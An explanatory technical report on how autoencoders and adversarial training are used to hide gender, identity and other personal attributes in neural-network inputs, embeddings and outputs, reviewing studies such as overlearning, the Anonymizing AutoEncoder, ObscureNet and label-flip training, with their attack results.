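# Autoencoder defences against attribute and identity inference in neural networks

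## What trained networks reveal about people, and where an autoencoder can intervene

Autoencoder defences aim to hide personal information contained in the data that a neural network takes in, computes, stores or returns. When a network performs a legitimate task, such as recognising whether the person in a photo is smiling, the vectors it computes usually contain more information than the task needs. Someone who obtains them may be able to infer the person's gender, ethnicity or identity. A defence tries to remove the extra information while keeping the network accurate at its task. An autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a short vector and rebuilds the data from it. That vector is a natural place to remove personal information, because everything used to rebuild the data has to pass through it.

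A trained network can reveal a surprising amount about people beyond what its task requires. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small image network on photos of 500 people only to tell men from women, which it did with 98.77% accuracy. They then trained a second network to name the person using only the vector from the first network's last hidden layer. The second network was right in 33.65% of cases, compared with 1.42% for always naming the most photographed person. An attacker who knew only the person's gender, and always named the most photographed man or woman, would be right at most 2.84% of the time, so gender alone cannot explain the result.

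The same experiment on other data gave leaks of very different sizes.

| Data | Task of the network | Task accuracy | What the attacker inferred | Attacker's accuracy | Guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub (faces) | gender | 98.77% | identity, 500 people | 33.65% | 1.42% |
| UTKFace (faces) | gender | 90.38% | race | 62.18% | 42.52% |
| Heritage Health (medical records) | mortality index above zero | 84.33% | age, in nine bands | 32.52% | 16.00% |
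| Twitter (posts) | author's age | 76.22% | author, 151 people | 38.46% | 6.93% |
| Yelp (reviews) | review score | 57.81% | author, 137 people | 33.09% | 15.88% |
| PIPA (faces) | identity | 77.34% | whether two faces share a photo | 87.95% | 68.50% |

Song and Shmatikov call the phenomenon overlearning, and argue that it occurs because features useful for one task are useful for others too. When they compared a network trained on gender with one trained on identity, layer by layer, the lower layers had learned very similar features very early in training. On FaceScrub even the higher layers were similar. They conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards such general features. They also found that a gender classifier trained on 500 people had moved further from its random starting point than one trained on 50, which is consistent with the conjecture but does not establish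 it. There is firmer evidence that leaving an attribute out of the training set does not keep it out of the vectors. Gender classifiers trained on faces of only one race still let an attacker infer race with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost exactly the figure for mixed training data.

Larger and newer networks leak in the same way. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, ran five published networks on repeated brain scans of the same patients, then searched for the closest match to each scan's vector. With the leakiest network, the closest match came from the same patient for 92% of scans in one collection and 99% in the other, compared with about 1% for random guessing. None of the five was trained to identify patients. Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four networks that developers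 use to recognise noises such as alarms and coughing. One two-second clip of each speaker was enough to tell five speakers apart with 43% to 72% accuracy, compared with 20% by chance. However, the test used only a hundred clips from five people, so it gives little evidence of how well the attack would work among many speakers.

### Encoders, codes and decoders

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = E(x)$, the code, which the literature also calls a latent representation. The decoder $D$ turns the code back into something like the input. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, state the training problem as finding the pair that minimises the average reconstruction loss:

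$$\min_{E,D}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\Delta\big(x,\, D(E(x))\big)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ measures the distance between the input and its reconstruction, usually from the differences between individual values such as pixels. Without a further restriction, the encoder and decoder could just copy the input. The most common remedy is a bottleneck, a code with fewer entries than the input, which forces the encoder to keep what matters most for reconstructing the input.

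The reconstruction loss does not distinguish private from harmless information. If gender helps to rebuild a face, an ordinary autoencoder tends to keep it in the code. A defence therefore has to add something to the loss or change the code afterwards.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) changes what the encoder outputs. For each input it gives a probability distribution, typically a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each entry of the code, and the decoder works from a random draw. The loss in its common form has two terms:

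$$c\,\lVert x - D(z)\rVert^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, weighted by $c$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution $q(z\mid x)$ is from the prior, a fixed standard bell curve. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that without this second term, the model could give each input its own narrow distribution, far from the others in the space of codes. The penalty pulls these distributions towards each other, which makes it harder to tell which input produced a given code and therefore harder to reconstruct that input.

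The front part of a classifier is also called an encoder. In any classifier, the early layers compute a vector and the later layers turn it into an answer. The early layers do the same job as an autoencoder's encoder even if nobody trained a decoder for them, and an attacker can train one later. When a trained network outputs such a vector to represent an input for reuse, the vector is usually called an embedding.

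### Attribute inference, identity inference and reconstruction

Attribute inference means predicting a sensitive property of a person from data released for some other purpose. Identity inference means working out whose data it is. Bajar and colleagues divide identity inference into two steps, linkage, which establishes that two records belong to the same person, and re-identification, which also requires a name attached to one of them. A reconstruction attack tries to recover the original input, such as a photo from its code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, describes attribute inference as partial reconstruction because it recovers selected hidden parts of a record.

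Protection against one of these attacks does not carry over to the others. In the brain-scan study, the network with the worst identity leak revealed the least about the patient's sex. Another network, SAM-Med3D, allowed only 14% of scans in the larger group of patients to be matched correctly, but it revealed sex with 86% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Li, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *DeepObfuscator*, found the same with faces. When they trained an encoder only to prevent reconstruction, the rebuilt pictures lost almost all distinguishing detail, but a classifier could still detect gender in them with 93.7% accuracy. When they protected only the attributes, the person was still recognisable in the rebuilt pictures.

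Membership inference is a different problem, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. Revealing this can cause harm if, say, everyone in the set has a rare disease. The terms overlap in the literature. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "attribute inference" for extracting a sensitive attribute from the training set when the attacker already knows other features. The attacks in this report mostly concern people whose data a finished model processes, whether or not they were in its training set.

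This difference also explains why differential privacy does not solve the problem. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, usually obtained by adding random noise, that the result of a computation depends very little on any one record in the dataset. It limits what an attacker can learn about whether a given person's record was included, but it does not aim to prevent conclusions from general patterns. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a smoker, Mr S. Because medical research shows that smoking causes cancer, anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is raised, but the research did not violate his privacy.

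Attribute inference from codes fits this example closely. The attacker's classifier applies a general pattern learned from other people, like the link between smoking and cancer, and the victim's code corresponds to the fact about Mr S. Training the encoder with differential privacy would protect the people in its training photos but not a stranger who later submits a photo, because the encoder computes the stranger's code from that photo.

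The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, makes a similar distinction in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. The guidelines use three criteria to test whether data are anonymous: no record should stand out as unique, no record should be linkable to others about the same person, and the data should allow no specific and meaningful inference about an individual. An inference counts as meaningful if it relies on the person's own data and could affect that person's rights and interests, but not if it comes from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

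### The basic attack

Most attacks on codes follow one procedure, which Song and Shmatikov set out in four lines:

1. The attacker collects auxiliary data: examples $x$, such as face photos, each with a label $s$ for the sensitive attribute.
2. The attacker passes every example through the encoder and records its code $E(x)$.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to predict $s$ from $E(x)$.
4. The attacker obtains a victim's code $z^*$, without the input behind it, and applies the classifier.

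The procedure covers the other attacks with small changes. For reconstruction, the attacker trains a decoder on pairs of codes and original inputs. For identity inference, the attacker can use names as labels, or skip the training and look for the most similar code in a reference collection, as in the brain-scan study. Identity inference needs an earlier record of the victim, while attribute inference works without one because the attacker can train on strangers' photos.

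How realistic this is depends on what the attacker has. The encoder is often easy to obtain, because many are public. If it isn't, Li and colleagues point out that an attacker can repeatedly query a cloud service with photos of known people and intercept the codes. Song and Shmatikov's attacker only needs to be able to run inputs through the encoder. The literature calls this black-box access, while a white-box attacker also knows the network's architecture and internal parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network*, use "black-box" more narrowly, for an attacker who sees only the model's predictions and confidence values. Knowing the architecture is particularly helpful for reconstruction. In the worst case Li and colleagues consider, the attacker builds a decoder that exactly mirrors the encoder.

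Auxiliary data vary in amount and in how closely they resemble the victim's, and they need not come from the same dataset. Song and Shmatikov gave their attacker a generous amount, half as many examples as the network had for training. An attacker may also have side information about the victim, such as a postcode or purchases. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker has none beyond the processed data, so its guarantees do not extend to an attacker who does. Finally, attackers differ in whether they know that a defence exists and how it works. One who knows and designs the attack accordingly is called an adaptive attacker.

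### Four places for a defence

In Li and colleagues' running example, a phone user wants a cloud service to determine whether the person in a photo is smiling. With small additions, this example shows every point where an autoencoder can intervene.

The earliest place an autoencoder can intervene is the input. The phone runs the photo through a complete autoencoder and sends the rebuilt version, altered so that it no longer shows, for instance, the person's gender. The service still receives a photo, so it can keep using its existing model.

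The phone can instead run the first layers of the smile classifier and send only the resulting code to the cloud, which runs the rest. Engineers already split models this way because phones have limited computing power. The defence is to train those first layers, the encoder, so that the code supports the smile prediction and little else. The service has to cooperate because its half of the model must work with the new codes. Language models have internal features of the same kind. A sparse autoencoder, which has a wide code with only a few entries active at once, can edit them.

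Suppose next that the service keeps an embedding of each face, for later comparison or to share with researchers. A face embedding stored for comparison is called a template. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a general arrangement in which the data's custodian fits a transformation once on its own labelled data and applies it to every embedding before release, leaving the original encoder unchanged. This protects people from later recipients and thieves, but not from the custodian, who has already seen the original data.

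The last place an autoencoder can intervene is the output, since even a prediction alone can reveal information about a person. *Robust Privacy* (2026) traces attribute inference to a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where an attacker combined the predicted dose with known facts about a patient to infer genetic markers. In the phone example, the service might return a probability of smiling that differs subtly between men and women. A filter can change those probabilities before anyone outside the service receives them, but it offers no protection against the service itself, which has the photo.

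### Reading the results

Every test of a defence reports at least two numbers. One is task accuracy, which shows how much the defence harms the network's performance when compared with the same network undefended and with guessing. On FaceScrub, the undefended gender network reaches 98.77%, about 45 points above the 53.53% from always guessing the more common gender. The undefended Yelp network reaches 57.81%, only about 15 points above the 42.56% from guessing, so the same drop in accuracy would remove a larger share of its advantage.

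Leakage is the success of the strongest attacker anyone tested, read against chance. Plain accuracy misleads when one group is much larger. If 90 of 100 people belong to one group, an attacker who ignores the codes and always names that group is right 90% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the accuracy within each group and averaging, which gives this attacker 50%, the chance level for two groups. For $k$ groups chance is $1/k$. Zhao and colleagues use a related measure, the attacker's advantage. For a yes-or-no attribute $A$ and an attacker's guess $\hat{A}$ it is

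$$\mathrm{Adv} = \big|\Pr(\hat{A}=1 \mid A=1) - \Pr(\hat{A}=1 \mid A=0)\big|$$

An advantage of 0 means the guess carries no information about the attribute, and an advantage of 1 means the guess determines it completely. For an attacker who does better than chance, the advantage is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one. The highest figure for sex in the larger brain-scan group, 90.9%, so corresponds to an advantage of about 0.82.

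Chance is sometimes too weak a baseline for judging attribute inference. *SoK* recommends a baseline that also uses proxy features, meaning other known facts that correlate with the attribute. An attacker who could already guess someone's age from their purchases gains little from a code that reveals it. The split between training and test data matters too. Chhaglani reports balanced accuracies of 73% to 100% for gender from sound embeddings, but the same five speakers could appear in both sets, so the classifier may have recognised voices from the training data. Bajar and colleagues kept each patient's scans in only one set, so their figures for sex apply to new people.

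A successful attack proves that the code contains information about the attribute, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better attacker may succeed on the same codes. Mutual information, the exact quantity behind these tests, measures how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the attribute. It is zero if and only if the code and the attribute are independent, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no attacker working from the code then has any advantage. Mutual information is very hard to measure for long codes, so most evaluations use trained attackers instead.

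A common measure of how closely a reconstructed image matches the original is MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity), which compares the structure of the two images at several resolutions. Li and colleagues use it on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean greater likeness, and reconstructions from their unprotected codes reached 0.9458. The older single-scale version, SSIM, runs from −1 to 1, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

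Researchers disagree about how well such scores measure privacy. *Privacy Partitioning* (2018) calls SSIM highly consistent with human perception, based on tests of image quality, which is different from recognisability. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) asked people whether they could recognise what was in images that four attacks had reconstructed from five datasets. Standard scores, including SSIM, correlated only weakly with the answers and often contradicted each other. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that nobody could recognise the person in the picture.

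## Rewriting the data before a model sees them

A defence at the input returns data in the same form as it receives, so existing apps can use the output without being changed. Given two seconds of motion readings, for example, it returns two seconds of altered readings. Researchers developed many of these defences for the motion sensors in phones and watches. A fitness app needs readings from the accelerometer and the gyroscope, which measure acceleration and rotation, to recognise walking or climbing stairs. Those readings can also reveal the user's gender, weight or identity.

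### Replacing sensitive activities

In *Replacement AutoEncoder*, Malekzadeh, Clegg and Haddadi (2017) try to hide what a person is doing rather than who they are. Their method cuts the readings into short windows and assumes that each window shows one activity. It also needs the activities sorted into three groups. *Privacy and Utility Preserving Sensor-Data Transformations* (Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues, 2019) later named these groups required, sensitive and neutral. For a step counter, walking is required because the app has to recognise it. Smoking might be sensitive, and sitting still is neutral because the app does not need it and the user does not mind revealing it.

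Simply deleting the sensitive windows would leave gaps that show when something sensitive happened. If an attacker learns from someone's browsing history that they are in a pub, a gap in the data suggests drinking. The Replacement AutoEncoder instead fills the gap with plausible neutral data. Its training has three steps:

1. Collect labelled windows of all three kinds to use as inputs.
2. Copy them to make the training targets, and swap every sensitive window in the copy for a randomly chosen neutral one.
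3. Train the autoencoder to turn each input into its target, minimising the squared difference.

The network therefore learns to copy required and neutral windows and to turn sensitive ones into neutral ones. Once trained, it does this for new, unlabelled windows. Malekzadeh and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits, treating 0 as neutral, the other even digits as sensitive and the odd digits as required. The network redrew 2, 4, 6 and 8 as zeros and left the odd digits recognisable.

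Replacement appeared to work equally well on motion data. One test used recordings from a car-factory worker and treated checking the doors, boot and wheels as the sensitive gestures. The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, fell from 97.9 to 0 out of 100 for these gestures, but only from 96.5 to 93.2 for the required ones. In the 2019 work, Malekzadeh and colleagues tested smoking with data from six people. The classifier recognised 97.5% of smoking windows in the original data but only 5% after replacement, and it classified nearly all the others as sitting still.

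However, these classifiers were trained on original data, so the scores do not show whether someone looking for replacements could find them. The 2017 work tested this separately. A detector trained on the user's own neutral data eventually learned to tell real neutral windows from replacements, at which point replacing windows protects the user no more than deleting them. A detector trained on another person's neutral data failed, wrongly rejecting about 70% of the real windows, but this test covered only one pair of people. The training method probably leaves a trace in the replacements, because when the targets are random, the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average neutral window, which is usually smoother than any real one.

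The method also cannot hide an attribute that shows in every window. In an experiment on phone data, Malekzadeh and colleagues treated jogging as sensitive and standing as neutral. Replacement cut the recognition of jogging from 99.3% to 1.4%, but a classifier still inferred gender with 97.1% accuracy, down from 98.9%. The walking windows had passed through almost unchanged, and the way people walk reveals their gender.

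### The Anonymizing AutoEncoder

Malekzadeh, Clegg and colleagues (2019), in *Mobile Sensor Data Anonymization*, designed a second autoencoder for information of this kind. It rewrites every window $X$ into a new window $X'$, and its objective has three parts:

$$\min\;\; \beta_i\, I(U;X') \;-\; \beta_a\, I(T;X') \;+\; \beta_d\, d(X,X')$$

Here $U$ is the user's identity, $T$ is the activity, $I$ is mutual information and $d$ is the mean squared difference between the two windows. Minimising the sum keeps little information about the user and much about the activity, while changing the readings as little as possible. The three weights $\beta$ set the relative importance of these aims.

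The two mutual information terms are too hard to compute directly, so the method uses classifiers in their place. One classifier learns to identify the user from the code, another learns to identify the user from the rewritten window, and a third learns to recognise the activity from the rewritten window. The training procedure then freezes all three and adjusts the autoencoder so that the identity classifiers do badly and the activity classifier does well. It repeats this cycle until the balance between the two goals is satisfactory. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns to defeat a simulated attacker.

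The identity loss is the most carefully designed part:

$$L_i = -\Big(U\cdot\log(\mathbf{1}-\hat{U}) + \log(1-\max\hat{U})\Big)$$

The vector $\hat{U}$ holds the probability that the classifier gives each user, and $U$ has a 1 in the true user's place and zeros elsewhere. The first term grows as the classifier gives the true user more probability. That term alone would stay low if the autoencoder always made Anna's data look like Ben's and Ben's like Anna's, but anyone who discovered the swap could reverse it. The second term therefore grows with the highest probability given to any user, so reducing it makes the classifier less certain.

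In the test, 24 people walked, jogged and went up and down stairs with a phone in their front pocket. A classifier identified the right person 96.2% of the time from the original data and 7.0% of the time from the rewritten data, compared with about 4.2% for guessing. The F1 score for recognising activities rose slightly, from 92.5 to 92.9. With an earlier method, which removed identity only from the code and did not check the decoder's output, the classifier was right 15.9% of the time.

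The test that made this look close to anonymity in 2019 favoured the defence, because Malekzadeh and colleagues trained the activity classifier on rewritten data but the identity classifier only on original data. A simple comparison in the same work suggests how much the choice of training data matters. When they reduced the sensor data from 50 readings a second to 5, an identity classifier trained on the full data recognised only 13.5% of people in the reduced data, but one trained on the reduced data recognised more than 60%.

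A search that needed no training also found traces of identity in the rewritten data. It ranked all 24 people by how closely their original data matched each person's rewritten data. Counting from zero, the correct person's average rank was 6.6, compared with 11.5 for a random order. This suggests that some of each person's movement pattern survived, though the result is far from identifying anyone.

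### Attacking a fixed mapping

An attacker who can run the autoencoder can exploit this weakness with the basic attack on codes, which trains a new classifier on labelled data that the autoencoder has rewritten. In *ObscureNet*, Hajihassnai, Ardakanian and Khazaei (2021) call this the re-identification attack, although in their tests it recovers gender and weight rather than identity. They assumed that 20% of the rewritten data had leaked with its true labels, trained a classifier on that part and tested it on the rest.

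The Anonymizing AutoEncoder, here trained to hide gender, did not withstand the attack. On MotionSense, the phone data from the same 24 people, a classifier trained on the original data had inferred gender from the rewritten data with 53% accuracy, but the newly trained classifier reached 88%, not far below the 93% possible without any defence.

Hajihassani (2021), in a thesis on the same research titled *Learning Representations for Anonymizing Sensor Data in IoT Applications*, suggests that such defences fail because they are deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and because they rely on fixed adversarial models. Determinism cannot be the whole explanation, because an autoencoder that turned everyone's walk into one standard walk would also be deterministic, and its output would reveal nothing about the walker. But a defence can defeat particular classifiers by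 changing how gender appears in the data without removing it. If the mapping is fixed, the new pattern is consistent, so another classifier can easily learn it.

### ObscureNet and random attributes

ObscureNet tries to keep the private attribute out of the code and then gives the decoder a false or random value for it. It builds on a conditional VAE, a variational autoencoder whose decoder receives a label $y$, such as the person's gender, along with the code $z$. A further network, the discriminator, tries to predict $y$ from $z$. The encoder and decoder minimise

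$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,y)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big) + \alpha \log P(y\mid z)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is the usual VAE penalty. The third falls as the discriminator assigns less probability to the true attribute. The decoder receives the gender separately, so the code does not need to contain it for accurate reconstruction, and the third term penalises the encoder for including it.

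Hajihassnai and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each activity, which allowed the networks to be smaller. To rewrite a window, the device first runs a classifier to identify the activity and choose the right pair of networks. It encodes the window, replaces the attribute and decodes the result. They compared three ways of replacing the attribute:

- The deterministic variant identifies the person's gender and always gives the decoder the other one.
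- The probabilistic variant picks one of the possible values at random for each window.
- The randomized variant gives the decoder a random mixture, such as 0.3 for one gender and 0.7 for the other, so the device does not have to identify the gender first.

The table shows how accurately an attacker inferred the attribute from rewritten data. In each cell, the first figure is for a classifier trained on original data, and the second is for one trained on the leaked 20%. MobiAct is a second collection of phone recordings, and the tests used recordings from 37 people in it. Its weight groups are up to 70 kg, 70 to 90 kg and above 90 kg.

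| Defence | Gender, MotionSense | Gender, MobiAct | Weight group, MobiAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 93.3% | 97.5% | 91.7% |
| Anonymizing AutoEncoder | 53.2% → 88.3% | 50.5% → 93.7% | 57.7% → 89.6% |
| ObscureNet, deterministic | 17.0% → 94.5% | 14.4% → 92.2% | 11.5% → 84.8% |
| ObscureNet, probabilistic | 54.3% → 78.2% | 52.7% → 68.0% | 49.8% → 60.4% |
| ObscureNet, randomized | 58.5% → 78.9% | 54.2% → 68.9% | 43.0% → 46.9% |
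| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 33.3% |

The deterministic variant has the lowest first figures, but they do not indicate privacy. If a classifier gets gender right only 17% of the time, an attacker can reverse each answer and be right 83% of the time. A classifier trained on leaked data learns this reversal automatically.

The random variants hide gender much better, but they still leak some information about it. If the code held no information about gender and the decoder received a random gender label, the output could not reveal the person's gender. The 78% to 79% accuracy on MotionSense suggests that the encoder left gender information in the code. Random replacement cannot hide that information, because it changes only the separate label. Some of the accuracy above 50% is due to the dataset having more men than women, since 14 of the 24 people were men and always guessing "man" would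 be right about 58% of the time.

The design of the test may also have helped the attacker. Each window held 128 readings and a new one began every 10 readings, so neighbouring windows overlapped almost completely. The attacker trained on a random 20% of the data, so the same people, and often nearly the same movements, appeared in both the training and test data. The results therefore apply better to an attacker who has some leaked data from the victims than to one who has only strangers' data.

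Data rewritten by ObscureNet remained useful for recognising activities. On MotionSense, recognition accuracy was 96.0% with both random variants, compared with 96.9% on the original data. An earlier VAE method, which shifted each code by the difference between the average codes of men and women doing the same activity, reduced accuracy to 84.8%. ObscureNet was also fast enough for small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, the probabilistic variant rewrote a MotionSense window in 2.9 milliseconds, and a new window arrived every 200 milliseconds.

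### Sensor defences since 2024

Fujimoto, Nakamura and Arakawa (2025), in *C-AAE*, found that the Anonymizing AutoEncoder protects less well when people perform a wider range of activities. The protection weakened further when the attacker used common classifiers based on decision trees instead of the convolutional networks of earlier tests. They therefore compress the anonymised stream by storing only the differences between successive values, in steps whose size adapts to the signal. This lowered the F1 score for re-identification by 10 to 15 points compared with the autoencoder alone, and activity recognition stayed within 5 points of the unprotected level. Compression alone was far from sufficient, reducing one tree-based classifier's F1 score for telling nine people apart only from 0.69 to 0.57.

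Other recent defences use diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise step by step. *PrivDiffuser* (2024) matched ObscureNet's activity accuracy of 97.0% on MotionSense and reduced the accuracy of gender inference by a further 3.1 points. Diffusion takes a lot of computation, but *CLOAK* (Yang and Ardakanian, 2025) reduces the computation by running diffusion on the short codes of a VAE, whose decoder then turns the new code back into sensor data. A vector trained to represent the activity guides the process, as does a classifier of the private attribute, which is used in reverse so that the generated data move away from that attribute. *CLOAK* needs little retraining to hide a different attribute, while ObscureNet would have to be retrained from scratch.

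In CLOAK's threat model, the attacker does not know whether the data have been altered, and so is weaker than the attacker who broke the Anonymizing AutoEncoder. This weaker attacker can train classifiers on public datasets but has no reason to pass those data through CLOAK first.

*CFD-HAR* (Gn, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lets users choose which of height, weight, age and gender to hide. Its encoder divides the code into one part for the activity and another for private attributes. Protecting all four attributes, rather than none, lowered the identification score from 0.79 to 0.11, but it also considerably lowered the activity recognition score, from 0.94 to 0.77.

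The settings in between are less predictable. Hiding weight alone gave an identification score of 0.21 and hiding gender alone gave 0.24, but hiding both gave 0.31, so a user who asked for more protection would have been easier to identify. Gn and colleagues infer identity from the attributes that a classifier predicts, and they do not report testing an attacker retrained on the output. Given the results for ObscureNet's deterministic variant, a low score on this kind of test is weak evidence of protection.

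*MIRAGE* (2026) gives clearer evidence because it retrains both the attacker and the legitimate user's model. It rewrites skeleton recordings, which track the positions of a person's joints over time. A recognition network retrained on the output identified 83.9% of actions, compared with 89.1% on the original recordings. The same network retrained to identify people was right 43.4% of the time, down from 75.4%. The strongest of six retrained attackers was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. *MIRAGE* therefore describes the result as reduced identity leakage rather than anonymisation.

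At one end of the range in the same comparison, a defence that alters each frame separately kept action recognition at 88.7% but left identification at 69.4%. At the other end, a defence that transfers the movement onto a different person's skeleton cut identification to 12.2%, but action recognition fell to 55.4%. No defence in the comparison both kept most actions recognisable and brought a retrained attacker close to chance.

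### Encoder–decoder face anonymisers

For photos, the aim is often to replace the face with a different one while keeping the pose, expression and background. Reconstruction losses make this difficult because they reward an output for resembling the input, and that resemblance includes the person's identity. *ReFaceX* (Muhammad, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes the tendency of anonymisers trained with strong reconstruction losses to keep identity as well documented. The distortion term of the Anonymizing AutoEncoder also favours keeping identity, since it penalises changes to readings that identify a person.

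ReFaceX faces additional pressure because it is meant to be reversible, so that authorised people can recover the original photo. The easiest way to make a face recoverable is to change it very little. The system works in three steps:

1. A face recogniser computes an embedding of another person, the donor. An encoder–decoder network redraws the original face with an identity closer to the donor's.
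2. A second network hides a short recovery vector in the pixels of the new picture.
3. An authorised recipient extracts the vector, and a recovery network uses it and the picture to rebuild the original.

During training, ReFaceX blocks the recovery error from influencing the network that redraws the face, so that network is not trained to leave traces of identity that would make recovery easier. Muhammad and colleagues trained the system with and without the block, then used face recognisers to score the similarity between original and anonymised faces on a scale from −1 to 1. The block lowered the average similarity from 0.028 to 0.008 for the recogniser ArcFace, with similar drops for two others, and barely affected the quality of the recovered pictures.

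This supports the claim that reconstruction losses preserve identity, but the practical gain is uncertain. Even without the block, the similarity was far below 0.20, the level at which the training stops penalising it. The test also used the same three types of recogniser as the training. All three had been trained on ordinary photos, like the identity classifier in the original test of the Anonymizing AutoEncoder. Average similarity also does not measure how often an attacker would find the right person in a large collection.

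The evidence on recovery is puzzling too. The recovered pictures closely match the originals in structure, with an SSIM of 0.938, but their reported ArcFace similarity is only about 0.10. The paper treats this low value as a success, although restoring someone's identity should raise the similarity.

If recovery works, the published picture must contain enough information to rebuild the original face, so its mutual information with the person's identity cannot be close to zero. The protection then depends on keeping the extraction and recovery networks away from attackers. Muhammad and colleagues count theft of the extraction network as a security failure. They claim no certified privacy and acknowledge that the hidden channel has no cryptographic guarantee.

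## Training an encoder against a simulated attacker

A defence at the input has to return a usable photo or usable motion readings, so it keeps detail that the task may not need. When the phone runs only the encoder and sends the code to a classifier in the cloud, the code doesn't have to resemble the input. The encoder can therefore discard whatever the classifier doesn't use, including information that would help an attacker infer a sensitive attribute.

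Adversarial training is the usual way to train such an encoder, and the Anonymizing AutoEncoder uses it. During training, a second classifier simulates the attacker by learning to predict the attribute from the codes. The finished system does not include this classifier.

### The min-max objective

Let $E$ be the encoder, $C$ the task classifier and $A$ the adversary. The two classifiers' losses, $L_{\text{task}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$, are both cross-entropies. For each example, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer, so confident right answers make it low and confident wrong ones make it very high. The training problem is

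$$\min_{E,C}\;\max_{A}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(E,C)\;-\;\lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}(E,A)$$

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so maximising over $A$ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. Training pushes the encoder towards codes that raise the adversary's loss while keeping the task loss low. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much privacy matters relative to the task.

With an ideal adversary, this objective would remove exactly the right thing. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, derive this from the fact that the best possible adversary gives each value $s$ of the attribute its true probability given the code $z$. Its average loss is then

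$$\min_A L_{\text{adv}}(E,A) \;=\; H(s) - I(s;z)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone sees the code. The encoder cannot change it, so raising this loss is the same as lowering the mutual information $I(s;z)$. But a real adversary is a network of limited size that is still being trained, so its loss can be high even when the code reveals the attribute.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the min-max objective to a full autoencoder. Their loss also includes the decoder's reconstruction error, which keeps the code useful for tasks not yet specified. Without the task and reconstruction terms, the encoder could satisfy the objective by giving every input the same code. The encoder gets a weak training signal if the adversary is too accurate and an uninformative one if it is too inaccurate. To balance the two, Edwards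 and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's training when its accuracy rose above 90% and the encoder's training when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped.

Training usually alternates between the adversary and the encoder. A common shortcut updates both at once, using a gradient reversal layer between them. This layer takes the gradients, which determine how each layer changes, and multiplies them by a negative number before they reach the encoder. The same step therefore improves the adversary and makes the encoder's codes less useful to it.

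The shortcut can make training unstable. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) compared simultaneous and alternating updates on handwritten digits, where the task was to read the digit while hiding which of 30 people wrote it. Simultaneous updates either gave slight protection or removed most of the features useful for reading the digit, with few results in between. Alternating updates gave a better and more continuous trade-off. *TraceDiffusion* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with an encoder meant to keep a person's identity and drop other facial attributes. A strong adversarial penalty tended to destroy the identity signal entirely, while a weak one left the attributes readable.

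### Why the adversary should be unsure rather than wrong

The min-max objective rewards the encoder most when the adversary assigns high probability to a wrong answer, but an attacker can reverse these mistakes if they are consistent, as tests of ObscureNet's deterministic variant showed. An ideal adversary would correct them immediately, but a real one may still be adapting to the encoder when training ends.

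Pittaluga and colleagues compared two ways of training an encoder against an adversary, using photos of places. Their encoders turned each photo into a 28-by-28 image meant to hide whether it showed an army base but still reveal whether it showed an airport terminal, or the reverse. One version of the training pushed the adversary towards the wrong label. The other used a "label-flip loss", which pushes the adversary towards the opposite of its current prediction, whether or not that prediction is right. This lowers the adversary's confidence instead of making it confidently wrong.

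They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its output until the accuracy stopped improving. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in every row of the table.

| Hidden category | Encoder training | Training-time adversary | Separately trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | towards the wrong label | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Army base | label flip | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| Airport terminal | towards the wrong label | 50.1% | 84.5% |
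| Airport terminal | label flip | 53.6% | 73.5% |

Ranking the methods by the training-time adversary's accuracy would have put the worse one first in both cases. The label-flip encoders still leaked private information, though much less than the original photos, on which classifiers reached 98.3% accuracy for army bases and 96.7% for airport terminals. They also kept most of the information needed for the task, with 91.6% accuracy when the task was to recognise airport terminals and 95.6% when it was to recognise army bases.

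Training the attackers to their final accuracy on protected images took between 1 and 4.5 million steps, whereas classifiers on the original photos passed 90% accuracy within 20,000 steps. Stopping the attackers' training early would have overstated how well the encoders protected the images.

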